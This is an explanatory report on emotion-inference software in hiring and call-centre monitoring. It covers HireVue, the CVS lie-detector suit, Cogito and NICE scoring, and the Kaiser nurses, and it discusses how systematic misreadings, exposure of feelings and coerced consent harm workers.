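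EPIC accused HireVue of deceiving the public by denying that it used facial recognition. That charge depends partly on how the term is defined. The FTC's definition includes technology that analyses the geometry of a face to predict emotions, whereas HireVue's denial, as quoted in EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), mentioned tracking faces "for identity recognition purposes". EPIC's other charge, of unfairness, doesn't depend on the definition. EPIC argued that applicants could not understand the assessment, challenge it or opt out, and could not easily avoid it because hundreds of major employers used it. It also objected that HireVue built its models from data on an employer's top performers, which can carry past bias into new decisions. These were allegations, and HireVue denied doing anything illegal.

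On 12 January 2021, HireVue announced that it had removed visual analysis from its new assessments. Maurer (2021), in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, dates the change to March 2020. The company's reason, according to Zuloaga (2021) in *Industry leadership*, was that software had become much better at analysing language, and adding non-verbal data no longer improved the predictions significantly. Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that non-verbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Parker said that, given people's concerns about bias, "it wasn't worth the incremental value".

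These figures are much smaller than the 10% to 30% of the score that had come from facial expressions. The two may not be directly comparable, since they come from different years and facial expressions can count heavily in a score while mostly duplicating what the words already convey. Still, they suggest that an applicant could lose several points over a misread face even though analyzing faces barely improved the employer's predictions. HireVue did not concede that its software had misread anyone, but such a small contribution is what one would expect if expressions in an interview reveal little about how someone will do the job.

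HireVue and its critics disagree about why it changed course. The company credited its own research, while EPIC (2021) stressed that the move followed EPIC's complaint and that HireVue had acknowledged the public outcry. The research and the public pressure probably both mattered, and Parker mentioned low value as well as public concern.

The change was also less complete than the headlines implied. According to a critique reposted by Low (2021), older assessments would keep facial analysis until they came up for review, so an unknown share of interviews still used it. The same critique reported that the fairness expert on HireVue's advisory board had quit in 2019 over the company's resistance to dropping video analysis. Zuloaga's announcement covered visual analysis but not tone of voice.

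With the announcement, HireVue published an audit by the consultancy ORCAA, which concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". But ORCAA had examined only one assessment, a ready-made one for people early in their careers. It also recommended that HireVue look for bias against candidates with different accents. Minority candidates, it found, more often gave very short answers, which were hard for the system to score and were passed to human reviewers.

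### The CVS lie-detector suit

Brendan Baker applied for a supply-chain job with the pharmacy chain CVS in Massachusetts around January 2021, took a HireVue interview and didn't get the job. He later sued under a state law that bars employers from giving applicants lie-detector tests. The law covers any device or written examination whose results are used to judge a person's honesty, and it requires every job application form to carry a notice of the ban.

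In the *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), Baker's lawyers alleged that HireVue sent candidates' videos to Affectiva, which Picard and el Kaliouby founded. Affectiva's software tracked anger, contempt, joy, smirks and other expressions, and HireVue used the results in an employability score for CVS. Candidates could be asked, for example, what they would do if they saw someone cheating on a test. The lawyers also quoted HireVue marketing that promoted video interviews as a way to "scale your lie detection" and "screen out embellishers". If the allegations were true, CVS was relying on inferred emotions to judge candidates' honesty.

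No court established whether CVS used an assessment that scored Baker's face. Baker applied about ten months after HireVue says it stopped putting visual analysis into new assessments, and one of the lawyers' sources for the link with Affectiva was a presentation from 2016. However, CVS may have been using an older assessment that still scored faces.

CVS asked the court to dismiss only the claim about the missing notice, arguing that applicants had no right to sue over the notice and that its absence had not harmed Baker. Judge Saris rejected both arguments in February 2024 (*Baker v. CVS Health Corporation*, FindLaw). The judge reasoned that the notice would have "primed him to view the interview more critically", even though it would not have told him that the interview was a lie-detector test. At this stage the judge had to take Baker's allegations as true, so the order does not establish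 what the software did.

The parties told the court on 17 July 2024 that they had reached a settlement, which HR Dive (2024) called tentative. Mealey's *Man, CVS Settle Claims Employment Interview Included Undisclosed AI Lie Detector* (2024) reports that the settlement covered Baker's individual claims, so it did not resolve the claims of other applicants he had hoped to represent. The terms are confidential, according to JD Supra's *Compliance Check*. No judge or jury decided whether an interview that scores expressions counts as a lie-detector test.

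Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024) reports that within two months, Baker's law firm had filed two more proposed class actions against retailers in Massachusetts, both alleging violations of the notice requirement. Lawyers may have focused on the notice because an applicant can prove that it is missing from a form much more easily than she can prove that software misread her face.

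### A headscarf and a deaf accent

Two other well-known cases often come up in discussions of emotion AI in hiring, though neither is clearly about emotion.

In early 2021, reporters at the Bavarian public broadcaster, Bayerischer Rundfunk, tested Retorio's software, which scored candidates on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. According to their report, reposted by Quintarelli (2021) in *Objective or Biased*, Retorio said the software analysed tone of voice, language, gestures and facial expressions, and made applications "faster, but also more objective and fair".

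Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* describes a test in which reporters had an actress change her appearance between recordings. Retorio's software rated her as less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. A bookshelf in the background also affected the ratings. Retorio replied that such factors also count in a normal job interview. That is probably true, but it undermines the promise that the software would be more objective than a human interviewer.

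The test shows that a score supposedly about the person can depend on what surrounds the face. Because the scores were for personality, it doesn't measure how often software misreads emotions. The difference matters legally in the EU, where the ban on inferring emotions at work extends to recruitment but doesn't cover personality scoring as such. The University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine* lets visitors try this effect for themselves by changing the lighting, putting on glasses or applying a filter. Its makers built it to demonstrate the problem, and it doesn't test any commercial product.

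The ACLU's complaint of March 2025 concerns a deaf Pawnee woman, D.K., who had worked for the software company Intuit during five tax seasons and earned a bonus every year. Her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion, and in 2024 Intuit asked her to take a HireVue interview. She requested a human captioner. Intuit replied that the software had subtitles, but she found none when she started the interview, so she relied on her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes. Intuit rejected her in August. Six weeks later she received feedback advising her to give more concise answers, project confidence and "practice active listening".

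The ACLU argues that speech recognition probably garbled D.K.'s answers before another program scored them. It cites a study in which several speech-recognition systems got half the words wrong, on average, when transcribing deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. The ACLU adds that Intuit had reason to know of the problem because its own software had earlier marked D.K. down for departing from a call script she had in fact followed. Intuit responded by moving her from phone calls to text chat.

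Both companies reject the complaint. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment", and Intuit said that it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If Friedman is right, no HireVue program scored D.K.'s answers, and only the complaints about the captions and about how people treated her would remain. The ACLU doesn't allege that software inferred her emotions, but the case is still relevant to emotion inference because a transcript with half the words wrong could make a confident expert look confused.

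### What applicants expect, and what nobody has counted

Workers told Nazanin Andalibi's research group at the University of Michigan that emotional surveillance made them anxious and distracted, partly because they tried to make the system read them favourably, and that their performance suffered, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Emotion AI will not fix workplace*. The group also interviewed 14 job-seekers in the United States, who raised concerns about harm. Applicants may well be distracted in the same way as workers, because someone who is monitoring her own face has less attention left for the question. Some of the job-seekers' objections would apply even if every reading were correct, since applicants would still lose control over who learns what they feel. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common these concerns are.

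Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, surveyed 400 students about AI that infers personal data, including emotional state, to predict which students will drop out or to pick the best job candidate. When the AI used personality traits or demographic data, participants expected stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation. Women, older participants and non-white participants were generally more worried. Participants expected inferences about creativity or motivation to make decisions biased or inconsistent in education, but not in hiring. The survey did not measure whether students had experienced any of these harms.

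Nobody appears to have published a count of applicants who were rejected because software misread their emotions. The available evidence consists of how the scores work, error rates from other settings, a few disputed cases and people's expectations. It indicates that wrongful rejections are very likely wherever an affect score weighs heavily in hiring decisions, but it isn't enough to tell whether there have been hundreds or hundreds of thousands.

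A vendor that stores old interviews could cheaply recalculate every score without the expression component and count how many applicants move across the cut-off. HireVue was well placed to do this when it dropped visual analysis. The count would include people whom the software had read correctly, so identifying the misreadings would also require applicants' own reports of how they felt. Finding out whether the rejected applicants would have done the job well would cost more, because an employer would have to hire some of them, chosen at random from those just below the cut-off, and compare their work a year later with that of people who had just passed.

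## How misreadings affect performance ratings and discipline

Applicants usually face emotion-inference software in a single interview, but a call-centre agent may face it on every call for years. A recurring mistake can therefore affect the agent's prompts, coaching and monthly rating, and can end up in a disciplinary file.

### From a live prompt to a monthly rating

In 2019, about 1,700 agents at the American company Humana Pharmacy were getting live prompts from Cogito's software, according to Hot Air's *Machines are training human workers to be more compassionate* (2019), a repost of a news story. An agent who sped up saw a speedometer icon and the words "You are speaking faster than usual". An "empathy cue" meant that the agent wasn't showing enough empathy. An agent who is rushing because the caller's phone battery is dying can ignore the prompt, and if nobody else sees it, the mistake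 only distracts her for a moment.

Other people often see the prompts that the software gives a call-centre agent. Cogito's *Real-Time Coaching and Guidance for Your Agents* explains that the software adds up an agent's prompts across calls to produce a coaching plan. At MetLife and Humana, supervisors also got a report on which agents had received the most prompts, according to a letter from California's labour federation, which says Cogito is now called Verint. The letter appears in *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a workplace surveillance bill. If a bad phone line led the software to prompt an agent 40 times to slow down, the report would show the supervisor the number of prompts but not the cause.

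Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings*, which draws on interviews with workers, reports that some employers used AI assessments of calls only for coaching, while others fed them directly into performance evaluations. Workers who got the feedback as coaching could adopt suggestions where they made sense. In evaluations, the context was often missing, which made the ratings more arbitrary, although managers had probably wanted to make them more rigorous.

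Some employers see only team averages. In *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), Sean O'Brady of McMaster University describes cases in Germany and Italy where managers are allowed to monitor teams but not individuals, and says that managers often agree with this arrangement. If the software wrongly takes eight points off one agent in a team of 15, the team's average falls by about half a point and nobody gets a warning. Averaging protects the agent less in a team of three, and not at all if the manager can click on the average to see individual scores.

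These arrangements can all run on the same software. An employer can turn a private coaching aid into a management tool by giving supervisors access to the data, so agents who welcomed the prompts have reason to ask who else will see them.

### Kaiser's advice nurses

Kaiser Permanente, a health plan that runs its own hospitals, is California's largest private employer. Its advice nurses answer patients' calls about questions such as whether a symptom needs urgent care. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) reports that, according to nurses, the company began testing an AI tool in summer 2024 that tried to assess empathy and tone in the voices of both nurses and patients.

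Nurses responded with a petition for patient privacy, more transparency and the right to exercise their professional judgement, using a slogan from earlier hospital protests, "Trust nurses, not AI". The test ended in November 2024, but union representatives heard that managers might bring the tool back. The petition may well have helped to end the test, though Kaiser has given no reason. KFF Health News' *Call Centers Replaced Many Doctors’ Receptionists* mentions a union flyer claiming that protests had delayed an "active listening" tool at some Kaiser call centres. It's unclear whether this was the same tool.

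One nurse, who asked The Markup not to name her, said the AI "did not understand our job and would grade us wrong all the time". Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, an advice nurse since 2010 and a union steward, said colleagues already felt harassed by surveillance and that AI grading made this worse. Debru Carthan, a Kaiser radiologist who sits on a union coalition's AI committee, worried that the tool could discriminate against nurses from different cultures.

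The nurses' complaint is plausible. A nurse who hears a caller describe a heart attack may speak quickly and firmly to get him to hang up and call an ambulance, and a tool that rewards a slow, warm voice would mark her down for it. But "all the time" is testimony, and measuring the tool's error rate would require comparing its grades with independent judgements of the same calls. The nurses' union was also about to negotiate a contract in which AI was likely to be an issue, so its members had a reason to stress the tool's faults.

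Kaiser's spokesperson, Vincent Staupe, declined to answer questions about the tool. In a general statement, Staupe said that tools in Kaiser's contact centres "support our quality assurance efforts and have human review and oversight", and that Kaiser doesn't share details of its internal systems. Human review can catch a wrong grade if the reviewer listens to the call before the grade counts, but it catches very little if the reviewer only looks at the grade.

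The nurses' other main complaint is about call length. They told The Markup that managers criticise them for calls longer than 15 minutes and that long calls affect their monthly scores. Kaiser denies using average call length to assess performance. Even perfectly accurate emotion inference wouldn't settle this dispute. Measuring both call length and emotion can put conflicting demands on nurses, though, because comforting a frightened patient takes time.

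Nicolle Pillion, who also answers patients' calls at Kaiser, says her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with technology that rates her empathy (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, CalMatters). This is one person's account, but it fits how the software works. Hoarseness adds noise to the voice and can narrow its range of pitch, and a model trained on clear voices could easily score both as a lack of warmth.

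### Why 400 calls don't cancel a voice penalty

Employers that score every call can reasonably argue that single mistakes cancel out in the average, but this is true only of random mistakes. Suppose two agents, Ines and Carol, both deserve 80 points out of 100 for empathy on every call. The software's score is typically off by 20 points in either direction because of noise on the line, a caller who shouts or a sentence it transcribes wrongly. Because Ines is hoarse, the software also takes eight points off each of her calls.

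The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of calls. The square root of 400 is 20, so over 400 calls the typical random error falls from 20 points to one. The penalty for hoarseness is the same on every call, so its average is still eight. If the random errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated from one call to the next, and the employer reviews anyone who averages below 75, the two agents' chances are:

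| Calls averaged | Typical random error | Voice penalty | Chance that Ines falls below 75 | Chance that Carol does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 56% | 40% |
| 25 | 4 | 8 | 77% | 11% |
| 100 | 2 | 8 | 93% | 0.6% |
| 400 | 1 | 8 | 99.9% | almost 0% |

On a single call, luck affects the score far more than hoarseness does. After 400 calls, Carol is safe from a review, while Ines is almost certain to face one for work that is just as good. Ines's average of about 72 also looks trustworthy because it hardly changes from month to month.

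The American agents surveyed in *Making Call Center Jobs Better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020) took an average of 33 calls a day, a rate at which an agent reaches 400 calls in about 12 working days.

Some checks can reveal the penalty, although more data can't. Supervisors could grade a hundred of Ines's calls without seeing the software's scores, but they may also hear a hoarse voice as cold. The employer could compare Ines only with her own past average, which includes the same eight-point penalty. A fall from 72 to 65 would then be informative even if the 72 itself isn't. This comparison wouldn't help an agent who becomes hoarse halfway through the year, and it would make the scores useless for ranking agents against each other.

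### When every call is on file

A manager can also search a complete set of recordings for an agent's worst moments. O'Brady, in the interview with Isaacs, says this has changed dismissals in unionised call centres, where an employer needs just cause to fire someone. A manager used to bring up a bad call, and the union could reply that the agent had been badly trained or had good figures for the year. Now AI can transcribe the calls, and a manager can search them for every error by an agent they want to get rid of. The manager's motive may be that the agent complained about working conditions or took a lot of leave, but arbitrators often don't recognise that the search was targeted.

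An agent who takes 33 calls a day handles about 7,500 a year. Even top performers make mistakes, and if just 1% of those calls go badly, the manager has 75 examples. O'Brady is writing about transcripts rather than emotion scores, but a flag for hostile tone would help the manager find the bad calls faster. It would also add some calls that weren't hostile to the manager's examples, since most flags for a rare emotion are wrong.

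Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University warned in a January 2024 news report reposted by Portside that errors by AI monitoring tools "can translate into unfair pay cuts or firings". Union contracts can reduce this risk. O'Brady mentions some that restrict managers' use of performance data for discipline and one that forbids keyword searches of calls. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), which represents many American call-centre workers, has negotiated contracts that require monitoring to serve coaching and development, its secretary-treasurer, Salaam, writes in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*.

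### What Cogito and NICE claim to achieve

Cogito's software evaluates more than 200 acoustic signals and responds within a few hundred milliseconds. In *Rise of the AI Coaching System* (2021), Cogito promises managers "more personalized, accurate and objective feedback" for their staff. Its *Augment Humans* promises employers shorter calls, more problems solved on the first call and, eventually, less stress for employees.

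In 2016, MIT News reported Cogito's case study of a health insurer whose agents had used the company's software in conversations with 300,000 members. Calls became 23% shorter, customer engagement rose by 25%, and enrolment in the insurer's services rose by 4%, worth a few million dollars in profit. Cogito also claims a 28% rise in customer satisfaction and a 63% rise in employee engagement during calls at Humana, according to Best Practice AI's *Humana achieves 28-percent increase in customer satisfaction by coaching agents and supervisors*. The enrolment figure is the most persuasive of these because sign-ups can be counted directly. The engagement figures depend on how engagement is defined, and Cogito has some freedom to choose a definition that favours its software.

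NICE's best-documented customer is Kaiser's pharmacy call centre in Northern California, which is separate from Kaiser's nurses' advice line. NICE's *Kaiser Permanente Brightens the Pharmacy Experience for Customers and Staff* describes a centre with 300 agents that handles 2.5 million contacts a year. Reviewers used to assess two calls per agent per month, using a form with 17 questions, some of them subjective. The software now scores every call for empathy, active listening, taking ownership and effective questioning. It also shows a live sentiment score during the call, and team managers can send agents alerts when a score is noteworthy.

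NiCE's software removes the unfairness of rating agents on only two calls. If each call's score had a random error of 20 points, the average of two calls would still be off by about 14, so a good agent could get a poor rating because both reviewers happened to pick bad days. Joenil Mistal, a senior manager at Kaiser, says in NiCE's *Case Study* that the centre now measures 1,000 calls instead of two. The centre also included union representatives in the pilot because it wanted agents to see the software as "a tool to help them, not to penalize them".

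The reported results are harder to interpret. Average call time fell by 14% within a year, but the software also gave agents links to internal documents and reminders about changed procedures, which could have shortened calls on their own. NICE reports that customers' sentiment improved in every team, while Mistal, in the other account, says only that it "hasn't dipped". The product itself measures sentiment, so both claims support the software only if its measurements are accurate. The satisfaction score from J.D. Power, an outside rating firm, is better evidence, but the centre's score was already high and did not clearly rise.

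One of the main advertised benefits may even harm agents. NiCE reports a 49% drop in "non-ready time", when an agent isn't available to take a call. Some of that time is surely wasted, but agents also use it to finish their notes or calm down after a caller has shouted at them.

Some agents don't mind the software. NICE reports that 94% of the pharmacy's agents use the live guidance, although they may value the document links more than the empathy scores. According to Best Practice AI, MetLife agents who spoke to TIME seemed untroubled by Cogito's oversight, and one recalled that managers had constantly described it as a tool to help staff improve.

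A fair test would give the prompts to a randomly chosen half of the agents in a centre, then compare customers' own ratings and staff turnover between the two halves after six months. Independent researchers have done a field study on a related question, what predicts an agent's stress. NYU Tandon's *Your Call Center Rep Is Emotionally Exhausted* describes their month in a South Korean city government's call centre, where 18 agents wore Fitbit trackers. The length of a call, the type of inquiry and the notes that agents typed were among the strongest predictors of stress afterwards. The study was small, covered only one office and did not evaluate Cogito or NICE. Still, it suggests that employers could use ordinary call records to learn a good deal about when agents need a break, without scoring anyone's voice.

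### What the call-centre surveys found

Doellgast and O'Brady have produced the largest body of independent evidence on how monitoring affects agents. It covers electronic and AI monitoring in general, and none of it isolates the effects of emotion inference.

Their first survey, in December 2017, matched about 2,100 CWA members to their employers. Of these, 87% said stress at their call centre was high or very high, and 77% said the same of their own stress. (NYU Tandon's article mistakenly gives 87%, rather than 77%, as the share of agents who experience high stress.) About 70% felt that employers used monitoring data mainly for discipline, while around 30% agreed that it helped to develop their skills. Yet 68% said that their supervisor treated them with respect, so the respondents were not simply people who disliked their bosses.

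Stress was highest among workers who reported heavy monitoring, frequent discipline, unreasonable targets and unfair pay. But the respondents were only about 5% of the union's members at those companies, and stressed workers may have been more likely to answer. Stress could also be partly a cause of the discipline, because agents who are already burnt out may make more mistakes.

In *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being*, a later analysis of 1,894 workers, O'Brady and Doellgast (2021) found that union bargaining and activism can reduce emotional exhaustion by making monitoring fairer and more focused on development. This fits the distinction between coaching and evaluation, as the same recording seems to do less harm when an agent expects it to lead to advice.

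In a 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 CWA call-centre members, a majority said automated feedback tools had a negative effect on stress, according to Salaam. Similar shares said the tools did not make work fairer or easier or improve customer service. Tools that find product information or help with training had a positive effect on job satisfaction, so the respondents weren't objecting to all AI. In another 2023 survey by the same researchers, cited by The Markup and covering four developed countries, nearly half of respondents said AI tools made their jobs more stressful. That survey also found that agents managed or monitored with AI had less time between calls and were more likely to feel emotionally drained. The shares reporting stress may differ because the first survey's figure covers only automated feedback, while the second's covers AI tools of any kind.

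Members also told the union about biased scores. Salaam names Cogito, CallMiner and XSell HiPER among the monitoring tools that concern them, and says workers of colour have reported discrimination by systems that judge empathy. Other members said the software failed to recognise certain pronunciations and styles of speech. Jeanna Schow, who has 23 years' experience of call-centre technology at Lumen, made the same point to US Senate staff, according to CWA District 2-13's *CWAer Brings AI Expertise to Senate Briefing*. These reports agree with the tests on dialect but, like the Kaiser nurses' accounts, don't show how often the errors happen.

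The software may matter less to workers than the people who use it. For *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 call-centre workers in the United Kingdom and Greece. The workers had many concerns about new technology, but tended to attribute them to managers, company culture and business models. If they are right, replacing a biased empathy score with an accurate one would leave much of the problem unsolved.

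### Performing for the score

Agents learn what raises their scores. A magazine published by National Nurses United (2018), a nurses' union, described a scoring key that counted advice nurses' caring and empathetic statements. "Good luck" did not count, and "Take care" counted only if the nurse used another such phrase in the call. A nurse who knows this can get credit by adding a sentence such as "I'm sorry you're going through that", whether or not the patient wants to hear it.

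Software helps workers learn more quickly how to raise their scores. At Kaiser's pharmacy centre, agents get "kudos" alerts when all four of their behaviour scores are in range, and guidance when they start to slip, so an agent can find out by trial and error which phrases and tones raise her scores. Some of what she learns will be good service. But suppose she discovers that saying "I completely understand how frustrating that must be" raises her empathy score by ten points. She will say it both to a man whose medicine hasn't arrived and to a woman who only wants to change her address. Her average score will rise, and the software will get worse at distinguishing her from a colleague who listens.

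Misreadings make performing emotion more tiring for some people than for others. Carol can score 80 by speaking normally, but Ines has to gain eight extra points on every call, perhaps by sounding brighter than the conversation warrants. This adds to the emotional labour her job already requires.

Other workers respond by holding back. One Kaiser nurse told The Markup that she used to help patients with humour but no longer feels comfortable doing so because she knows the calls are recorded. Agents can also face discipline for following the software. CWA members report that some of the scripts that monitoring systems enforce include solutions that break company policy.

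*It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of Reddit posts and interviews with workers in several sectors, found quieter forms of resistance, such as commiserating with colleagues and using technical tricks to get around monitoring. It describes these as ingenious but limited, because they leave the monitoring in place. Such resistance also corrupts the data. Green cites Amazon, where workers gamed a leaderboard that the human resources department had built to track AI, as a warning to employers that tie AI-based measures to ratings.

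### Reading a team's mood from its chat

Analysing a team's messages seems gentler than scoring individual calls, because no single message has to count against anyone. If the share of negative messages rises after a reorganisation, a manager learns that something may be wrong before people start to resign. The software can also compare more messages over a longer period than any manager could read.

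The averages are easy to over-interpret, though. Suppose a team of 12 sends 600 messages a week, and the share that the software marks as negative rises from 10% to 15%. That is 30 more messages, and one person arguing all week with technical support about a broken laptop could have written them all. A fall can also mislead. If people find out about the analysis and move their complaints to a private group on their phones, the negative share will fall even if the team is no happier.

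Since the analysis can't identify a cause, the experts Green interviewed recommend asking people directly. Robin Erickson of The Conference Board, a business research group, gives the example of staff turnover rising from 8% to 10%. An employer can't tell whether one poor manager is responsible until it surveys employees about whether they plan to stay, and why. Keyia Burton of Gartner would combine the analysis with direct questions, partly because asking has some value in itself. But employers tend to disappoint the employees they ask. In one survey Green cites, only 48% of employees without management duties had seen positive changes from their feedback.

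Some vendors, including Smarsh and Global Relay, now sell tools that use language models to search messages for bullying and harassment by individuals instead of measuring general mood (Dunham, 2026, *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?*). These tools could help the employees whom other monitoring tends to harm. Christopher To, who teaches human-resource management at Rutgers University, notes that a manager may be pleasant in meetings and cruel in private messages, and that software can follow this pattern over years and across several subordinates.

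The software can't see what happens in person, and harsh words on the screen may be a joke between friends or a manager setting a legitimate limit. To compares using it to judging a film from a few scenes. He advises employers to use the flags only to decide which cases a person should look at first. He also advises them to ask vendors for results by protected group and for rates of false alarms and missed cases, ideally checked by outsiders. Robert Hurley, who studies trust in organisations at Fordham University, adds that employees who trust their employer may believe the monitoring is for their benefit, while those who don't will see it as intrusive. Staff are therefore likely to be most careful about what they type at the companies with the most bullying.

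## What workers lose even when the reading is correct

Suppose a company installs a device that is never wrong about what its employees feel or why. It shows Tom, a manager, three things that Leila, an accounts clerk, has not told him. On Monday he reads that she is grieving for her brother, on Tuesday that she is afraid of losing her job, and on Wednesday that she is angry about her pay.

Tom gives a demanding project to somebody else to spare Leila, but she wanted it because work takes her mind off her brother. When they discuss her pay a week later, Tom can offer a rise of up to 5%. Without the device he would have offered 4%, in case a lower figure made her leave. But he knows she is too frightened to leave, so he offers 2% and she accepts. On a salary of £30,000, the difference is £600 a year.

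Leila suffers harm from exposure, because she loses the project and the money when Tom learns something true. Dana's lower quality score in the insurer's call centre was harm from error, because the software mistook the effects of a bad phone line for anger. More accurate software reduces harm from error, but it can increase harm from exposure, because managers have better reason to act on its readings.

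Workers can also be harmed by believing they are being watched. Suppose someone unplugs the device on Thursday without telling the staff. It can no longer misread or reveal anyone's emotions, but Leila still spends the day keeping her face calm instead of concentrating on the accounts. A hidden device would reveal her emotions to Tom without causing her this strain, at least until she found out about it.

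### What 15 workers described

For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 American workers between June and October 2021, for about 90 minutes each. The researchers recruited workers who knew about employer monitoring in general, to avoid attracting mainly people who already objected to emotion AI. Six workers (three customer service representatives, a teacher, a healthcare aide and a research associate) said their employers already used software to infer how they felt. The other nine didn't know of any such software at work, so the researchers asked them to imagine that the monitoring they already had, such as security cameras, could also detect emotions.

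The healthcare aide described a colleague who was pregnant and hadn't told their employer. The employer, which used software to analyse staff's emotions during conversations with patients, raised concerns about her negative emotions and said she wasn't warm enough. She felt forced to explain that she was pregnant. The employer then told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left. The aide attributed the negative emotions to the pregnancy, so the software may well have been right. If so, more accurate software wouldn't have saved her job. The story is second-hand, and the employer might tell it differently.

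One of the customer service representatives worked in a call centre that analysed webcam recordings. A colleague's performance review, which drew partly on this data, suggested that the colleague was dissatisfied with the job, and managers began to doubt the colleague's ability to do it. The reading of dissatisfaction may also have been correct, but the managers treated a feeling as evidence about ability, and plenty of dissatisfied people do their jobs well.

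Even a correct reading can mislead a manager who doesn't know the cause. An insurance claims adjuster said he might be upset at work because of bad news about a relative or the loss of a favourite television character. A factory supervisor said that being furious enough to want to shoot someone didn't mean she would do it. But she also thought that detecting tiredness could prevent accidents with dangerous machinery.

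One participant, an audit manager, recalled firing a woman without cause and said emotion records would give an employer "concrete data" to "build a case" in such situations. Accurate records would help an employer do this at least as well as inaccurate ones, much as a searchable file of real calls already does.

### Emotional privacy

Roemmich and colleagues introduced the term "emotional privacy" for privacy over one's emotions, which in practice means control over who learns or guesses what one feels. A person can have emotional privacy without keeping an emotion secret. Leila's family knows about her grief, and she has told a friend at the next desk. She had emotional privacy because she chose whom to tell, and she lost it when Tom found out from a screen.

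People can also want privacy for feelings they have no reason to hide. One teacher objected that the software might show that she was "really happy", which she didn't think anyone needed to know. A social worker in the same study didn't mind an employer asking about her feelings in a survey, because she could decide what to answer. *Towards Accounting for the Human in Emotion Recognition Technologies*, a summary of a research project, reports that people find accurate inferences uncomfortable and see them as a threat to their agency.

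Data protection concerns how an organisation handles personal data, including what it collects, who can see the records and how long it keeps them. Tom's company could encrypt Leila's readings, show them only to Tom and delete them after 30 days. These precautions would help prevent leaks, but Leila would still have lost her emotional privacy on Monday morning. A colleague who noticed her red eyes and told the whole office would also invade her emotional privacy, even though no computer was involved.

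Scholars disagree about what makes such a disclosure wrong. Gajavalli and colleagues discuss a leading theory, Helen Nissenbaum's "contextual integrity", which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where it was shared. This explains why Leila's friend may know about her grief but Tom may not. But norms change, and if mood cameras became as ordinary as door passes, Leila would have weaker grounds to object under this theory.

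Gajavalli and colleagues instead define privacy as protection from harms such as discrimination and manipulation. Their definition covers inferred data and applies whether or not the data was secret. It fits Leila's lost pay rise very well but fits the happy teacher's case less well, because she objected to the disclosure itself and mentioned no resulting harm.

### Emotional labour when acting no longer works

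In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild used the term emotional labour for managing one's feelings, or how one shows them, as part of a paid job. People also do this unpaid in private life, for example when they hide their disappointment at a present. Hochschild distinguished surface acting, in which a person changes only what shows, from deep acting, in which the person tries to change the feeling. A flight attendant who smiles at a rude passenger while fuming is surface acting, while one who stops being angry by imagining that the passenger is afraid of flying is deep acting.

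Surface acting protects emotional privacy. A flight attendant can give the airline the smile it wants while keeping her anger to herself. If a device detected the anger behind the smile, she would lose that privacy and could satisfy her employer only by ceasing to be angry.

Software can have this effect whenever workers believe it might be accurate, even if it isn't. The teacher who knew she was subject to emotion AI taught remotely while software analysed her face and voice. She controlled both to hide her disagreement with an automated lesson plan. Her employer used the results to coach teachers on how they should feel about their lesson plans, and warned them that they might not be rehired. When teenagers insulted her, she believed she wasn't allowed even to feel angry, because one heated day could lead to an investigation.

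The burden is heavier for workers whom customers treat badly. Two Black women in the study, a healthcare aide and a customer service representative, described staying cheerful with racist patients and customers while software monitored their emotions. An employer could use an accurate reading of distress to relieve someone of an abusive call, but the representative said the software prompted her to smile more when it rated her as not "perky" enough.

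Monitoring can also affect how workers treat one another. In the call centre with the webcams, everyone complained about the software, but only in person, where they thought the company wouldn't record it.

### Consent when refusal may cost a job

Of the six workers who knew about emotion AI at their workplace, only the representative whose call centre used webcams said that his employer had asked for consent. He called it an "all-in-or-nothing sort of situation", in which people had to sign if they wanted to keep their jobs, and said that a co-worker had to leave over the form. A signature obtained this way is very weak evidence that the worker accepted the monitoring.

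Consent means little unless a worker can refuse, or withdraw later, without losing pay, shifts or prospects. Even then, the employer might later use the data in a way the worker hadn't considered. Andalibi, a co-author of the interview study, writes in *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025) that it is still unclear how to ensure that people can give meaningful consent to emotion AI.

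Accurate software can make it harder for workers to refuse. Suppose Tom's company lets ten employees choose whether to use the device, and they rate their contentment with their jobs from 1 to 10, with one employee at each level. If all ten refuse, Tom can only assume that each is at the average, 5.5. The five who are happier than that can improve his opinion of them by opting in. The average of those still refusing is then 3, so the people at 4 and 5 opt in as well. The person at 3 follows, then the person at 2, which leaves only the unhappiest employee refusing and lets Tom identify that person.

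Economists call this process unravelling. It would probably stop earlier in a real office, because some contented people would refuse on principle, which would make refusal less revealing. Frequent mistakes would also slow it, since a contented employee would risk a bad score by opting in. But an employer can't assume that a high take-up rate, such as the 90% in the British trials of wearable badges, shows that people felt free to say no.

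### What a worker needs to contest a reading

A worker can't dispute a reading without knowing that it exists. According to Georgia Tech (2025), most people don't know that emotion AI exists, although it has influenced hiring decisions. It is especially easy to miss when it uses cameras, because workers don't have to answer questions, as they do in surveys, or keep a wearable sensor charged. *WELD (2025)* describes a dataset of facial expressions that researchers gathered over several years through one organisation's existing security infrastructure. An employee who walked past the same camera every day couldn't see that its purpose had changed. Notice to workers therefore has to cover new uses of old equipment as well as new equipment.

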